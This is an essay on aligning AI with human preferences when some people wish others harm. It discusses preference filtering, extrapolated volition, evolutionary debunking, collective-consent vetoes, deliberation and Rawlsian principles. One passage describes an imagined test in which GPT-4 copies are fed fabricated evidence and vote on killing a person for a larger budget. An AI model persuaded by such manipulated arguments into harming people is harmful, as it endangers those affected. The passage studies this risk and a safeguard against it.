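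The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues that social decisions should count a person's concern for others, whether kind or malicious, only to the extent that it affects that person's own welfare. This avoids judging motives. It would exclude a fanatic's principled wish for strangers to suffer, but it would also exclude principled objections to harm.

In the earlier example, option A changes nothing, while option B slightly pleases 51 people and ruins 49. If ten of the 51 oppose B on principle, A wins a majority vote by 59 to 41. If the vote counts only what each person stands to gain or lose, B wins by 51 to 49. The argument that pooled preferences are safe relies on people's concern for others, so it no longer holds if a filter removes that concern.

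### What people would want if they knew more

Other proposals correct preferences instead of removing them. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi imagines a man with pneumonia who asks for a useless drug because he mistakenly thinks it works best. Harsanyi would count the man's informed preference, which is for the drug that works.

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition applies a similar correction to everyone at once. As Gabriel quotes it, the proposal is also based on what we would want if we "were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. If someone were ashamed of their bad temper, it would use the preferences they would have without it.

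The hope is that much cruelty rests on mistakes, and some of it does. For example, many supporters of torture in the Red Cross survey said that learning of the UN ban changed their minds. Under majority rule, correcting a few people's mistakes can change the outcome. When 57% of Americans leaned towards bombing an Iranian city, the majority would have disappeared if one supporter in eight had changed sides after a mistake was corrected.

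David Althaus is less hopeful, arguing in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* that malevolence and fanaticism could survive even long, careful reflection. Some people with sadistic or psychopathic traits would get rid of these traits if they could, but others endorse them and regard empathy as weakness. Fanatical ideologies forbid their followers to question them, and often teach that making wrongdoers suffer is good.

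How far this applies to fanatics depends on the procedure. A fanatic who refuses to hear criticism may not change his views in a real debate, however long it lasts. But coherent extrapolated volition is based on what he would want if he knew the facts, even if he is unwilling to learn them. If he hates heretics because he thinks they cause plagues, better information should weaken his reason for hating them.

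Althaus also quotes the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who wrote that "the blessed will rejoice in the punishment of the wicked." Aquinas had reflected more carefully than most people ever will, so careful thought alone does not remove such views. But he believed that hell was real, and it is hard to say what he would have wanted without that belief.

Sadism that a person endorses is a more serious problem because it need not involve a mistake. Gabriel, following the philosopher David Hume, points out that people can be fully informed and reason well yet still want to hurt others. Harsanyi also thought malice could be among a person's true preferences, so he excluded it separately after correcting for errors.

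The number of people who want others to suffer matters less under majority rule than under bargaining, where Cederborg showed that even a small group of them can demand a great deal. Idealisation would have to change nearly all of them to make that kind of bargaining safe.

Idealising preferences also gives power to whoever decides which choices to exclude. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objects that Harsanyi's theory becomes inconsistent, and potentially hostile to individual freedom, when it screens out choices that people make rashly or in strong excitement.

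Harsanyi argues that the final test must always be the person's own preferences. If a drug addict thinks carefully about whether he would be better off without the drug, whatever he concludes is his informed preference. This test is a good safeguard when we can give someone the facts and ask again. It is much weaker for coherent extrapolated volition. Nobody can ask eight billion people what they would think after centuries of growing up together, so a developer could mistake their own values for the answer.

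### Evolution and the moral record

Another way to correct preferences is to examine where they came from. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) adapt an example in which a woman learns that somebody gave her a pill designed to make her believe baobab trees are native to Australia. Her belief could still be true by coincidence, but she no longer has a good reason to hold it.

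According to evolutionary debunking arguments, we lack good reasons for holding many of our values because natural selection shaped them. Natural selection, on this view, favours whatever helps creatures reproduce, whether or not it is morally right.

Dale and Saad cite Wiegman's attempt to debunk retribution. If the urge to make wrongdoers suffer evolved because it deterred cheats, its strength would be poor evidence that anyone deserves to suffer, and a designer might give it less weight. Dale and Saad suggest that a designer could also exclude people whose preferences come almost entirely from debunked beliefs about insiders and outsiders.

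But harm aversion probably evolved too. Richard Joyce, whom Dale and Saad discuss, argues that our whole capacity for moral judgement evolved to foster cooperation. That would debunk the reluctance to hurt people as well as the urge for revenge. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that evolution undercuts selfish values but not impartial concern for everyone. If they are right, debunking favours concern for distant strangers more than the dislike of performing a violent act, which seems to be a large part of many people's harm aversion.

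Dale and Saad worry that even a bad argument of this kind could persuade a powerful AI system to abandon a value it ought to keep, though they don't claim that any of these arguments succeeds. They therefore propose a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks that can act only when most or all of its members agree.

In one imagined test, three copies of GPT-4 see fabricated evidence that people think early death is bad only because of how humans evolved. The copies then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget. The person does not exist, but the copies do not know this. If the killing requires a unanimous vote, one refusal is enough to prevent it.

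The same rule would block many good actions. If each member independently approves a good proposal 90% of the time, three members will all approve it 73% of the time, but 20 members only 12%. Dale and Saad accept that a large parliament of this kind might hardly ever act, and that the idea is much less attractive where inaction is dangerous, as in motorway driving.

They also claim more broadly that humanity's moral record suggests aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. The record is terrible, but it mostly shows what people did under particular governments and institutions, not what the pooled preferences of everyone affected would have been, since slaves and conquered peoples seldom had a vote. Gabriel makes a more modest argument that is harder to dispute. Because people in the past accepted serious injustices and we may be doing so now,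 it would be a mistake to tie AI too closely to today's morality.

### Limits on what the pool can decide

Rights protect people without requiring anyone to know the motives behind others' preferences. Gabriel describes rights as claims that individuals hold against collectives and that resist aggregation. If the 49 people have a right not to be ruined, B is ruled out no matter how many people want it or why.

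Deciding which losses to rule out is difficult because almost any act makes someone worse off. A new bakery takes customers from an old one, and a marriage disappoints a rival. Cederborg suggests that people should have a say over preferences about them. That covers hostile wishes, but a veto over every loss would block most ordinary activity. Even doing nothing could be vetoed, since withholding a medicine hurts the patients who need it.

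Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, propose a more flexible limit, which they call collective consent. Each person ranks the options and says which ones they find acceptable. The rule then identifies the options to which society consents, which could be all of them or none. In the version they favour, a group of people who all find an option unacceptable can block it if:

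objectors / people who accept the option > 1 − share of options that every objector prefers

In the example, all 49 objectors prefer A to B. A is half of the available options, so the ratio has to exceed 0.5. It is 49/51, or about 0.96, so the objectors block B. A rule that accepted any option with majority approval would have accepted B.

In fact, 34 objectors would be enough, because 34/66 is about 0.52, while 33/67 is only 0.49. The number needed also depends on what else is available. The table assumes that everyone who isn't an objector accepts B:

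| Available options | Objectors needed out of 100 |
|---|---|
| A and B | 34 |
| B and nine options that every objector prefers | 10 |
| A and nine similar versions of B | 48, to block the mildest version |

A small minority can therefore block an option when there are many better ones. But whoever draws up the list has a lot of influence, since adding versions of B makes B harder to block, just as it raises B's score under the Borda count.

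Dong and colleagues also compared rules for accepting AI responses, using 319 sets of four responses to ethical prompts. In 50 sets, accepting every response with majority approval would have let through at least one that objectors could have blocked with a veto proportional to their numbers. The rule they favour never let such a response through.

This kind of veto protects objectors whatever their reasons. A hostile third of the population could block a response that treats a minority as equals, but it could not impose a cruel one on everyone else. Letting people block responses without letting them impose any is worthwhile when the system can safely do nothing. But if the 51 people in the example found A unacceptable, both options would be blocked and the system would still have to do something. People might also exaggerate their objections to gain more influence, a problem Dong and colleagues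 leave for later work.

### Discussion before the vote

Developers could also keep the same rule for counting preferences but change how people form them. For example, they could ask a panel to hear evidence, discuss a question and give reasons before voting. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes a proposal by Edelman and colleagues to record the justification for a value along with the value. This should make it easier to spot preferences that result from manipulation or imbalances of power.

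Two experiments give the idea some support. Groups in Bauer and colleagues' money-destroying game did much less damage when they had to discuss and justify their choice, and a single question about ethics lowered support for bombing an Iranian city. Neither experiment closely resembles a panel that spends several days discussing a rule for AI systems, so the size of the effect on such a panel is uncertain. The groups that discussed their choice also had to defend harming people who had done nothing wrong, whereas a panel that shared a grievance might find reasons for harm quite easily and grow more confident as its members agreed with one another.

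Who takes part also matters. Li cites a study by Bergman and colleagues in which people from historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI systems and produced rules that differed from the developers' own. Involving such groups could reveal harms that others miss. But Li warns that deliberation could deepen inequality, because it works best for communities that already have the organisations and resources to support it.

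Asking a panel for reasons helps most when someone can reject bad ones, as courts could reject the reasons the Swiss councils gave. If a developer decides which reasons to reject, the panel has much less power than it seems.

### Principles that different moralities can share

Gabriel would build AI around principles instead of preferences. People can agree on a principle for a particular purpose without agreeing on morality as a whole. The philosopher John Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. For example, one person may support human rights because they think life is sacred, another because they see rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state, and a third because they think rights reduce suffering. Gabriel notes that scholars have found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

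Principles also have a practical advantage. Many of the Americans who said that targeting civilians is always wrong still chose to do it in a particular case. A system that followed their principle would be safer than one that followed their choices, provided the principle was firm enough to override those choices.

Rawls also suggested that when people disagree, we can choose principles by imagining what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 100 people would have a 51% chance of gaining 1 point from B and a 49% chance of losing 100. They would lose 48.49 points on average, so they would reject B.

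The veil does not settle every case, because two sensible people behind it can choose different principles. If each of the 49 lost only 1 point under B, the average result would be a gain of 0.02. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, points out that a chooser who maximises the expected result reaches utilitarian conclusions, as Harsanyi showed, and would accept B. Rawls would still reject B because he wanted to put the worst-off first.

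This leaves the question of who chooses, which Gabriel considers one of the main difficulties. He cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found growing agreement on five principles, including avoiding harm. But the documents differed on what the principles meant and how to apply them. Companies produced the largest share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little representation. Some of the agreement may therefore be only on wording, among people with similar backgrounds.

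Gabriel replies that the public could discuss and vote on the principles. That seems sensible, but it brings back the problem of combining people's views. Neuman observes that strong public support for a discriminatory policy would not make it just, and the same is true of a discriminatory principle.

### The case for counting everyone

Most of these proposals let someone decide which wishes are malicious, what people would want on reflection, or which rights to list. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) point out that a few decision-makers already make many of the most important choices in AI development. They want public input at every stage, starting with whether to build a system at all.

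Nothing in the studies of obedience, markets or voting suggests that powerful people are more reluctant to cause harm than everyone else. Althaus notes that malevolent people often lead fanatical movements, so the people who end up in charge may be worse than average. Even if they were typical, relying on a few of them would be risky. The table shows how often a harmful option would win if we chose the deciders at random and they voted independently:

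| Share of people who would choose harm | One decider | Five deciders | 101 deciders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.1% | almost never |
| 30% | 30% | 16% | almost never |
| 55% | 55% | 59% | 84% |

Pooling preferences strongly protects against rare malice. If one person in 20 would abuse control of a powerful AI system, giving control to one person chosen at random carries a 5% risk of abuse, while giving it to a large electorate carries almost none. But if most people would choose a harmful option, a larger group makes that option more likely to win.

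Gabriel gives further reasons to let people vote. Voting treats them as equals, and more of them live under rules they have endorsed. It can also give a decision legitimacy, which a correct principle may lack if a company imposes it. These are strong reasons to give the public a say even when experts would make slightly better choices. They apply less well to decisions that mainly affect people who cannot vote.

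Voters can also choose to limit their own power. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that the public should decide how much weight each group's preferences get, perhaps through a council that discusses the question with expert advice. Swiss voters did something similar when they declined to take back full power over citizenship.
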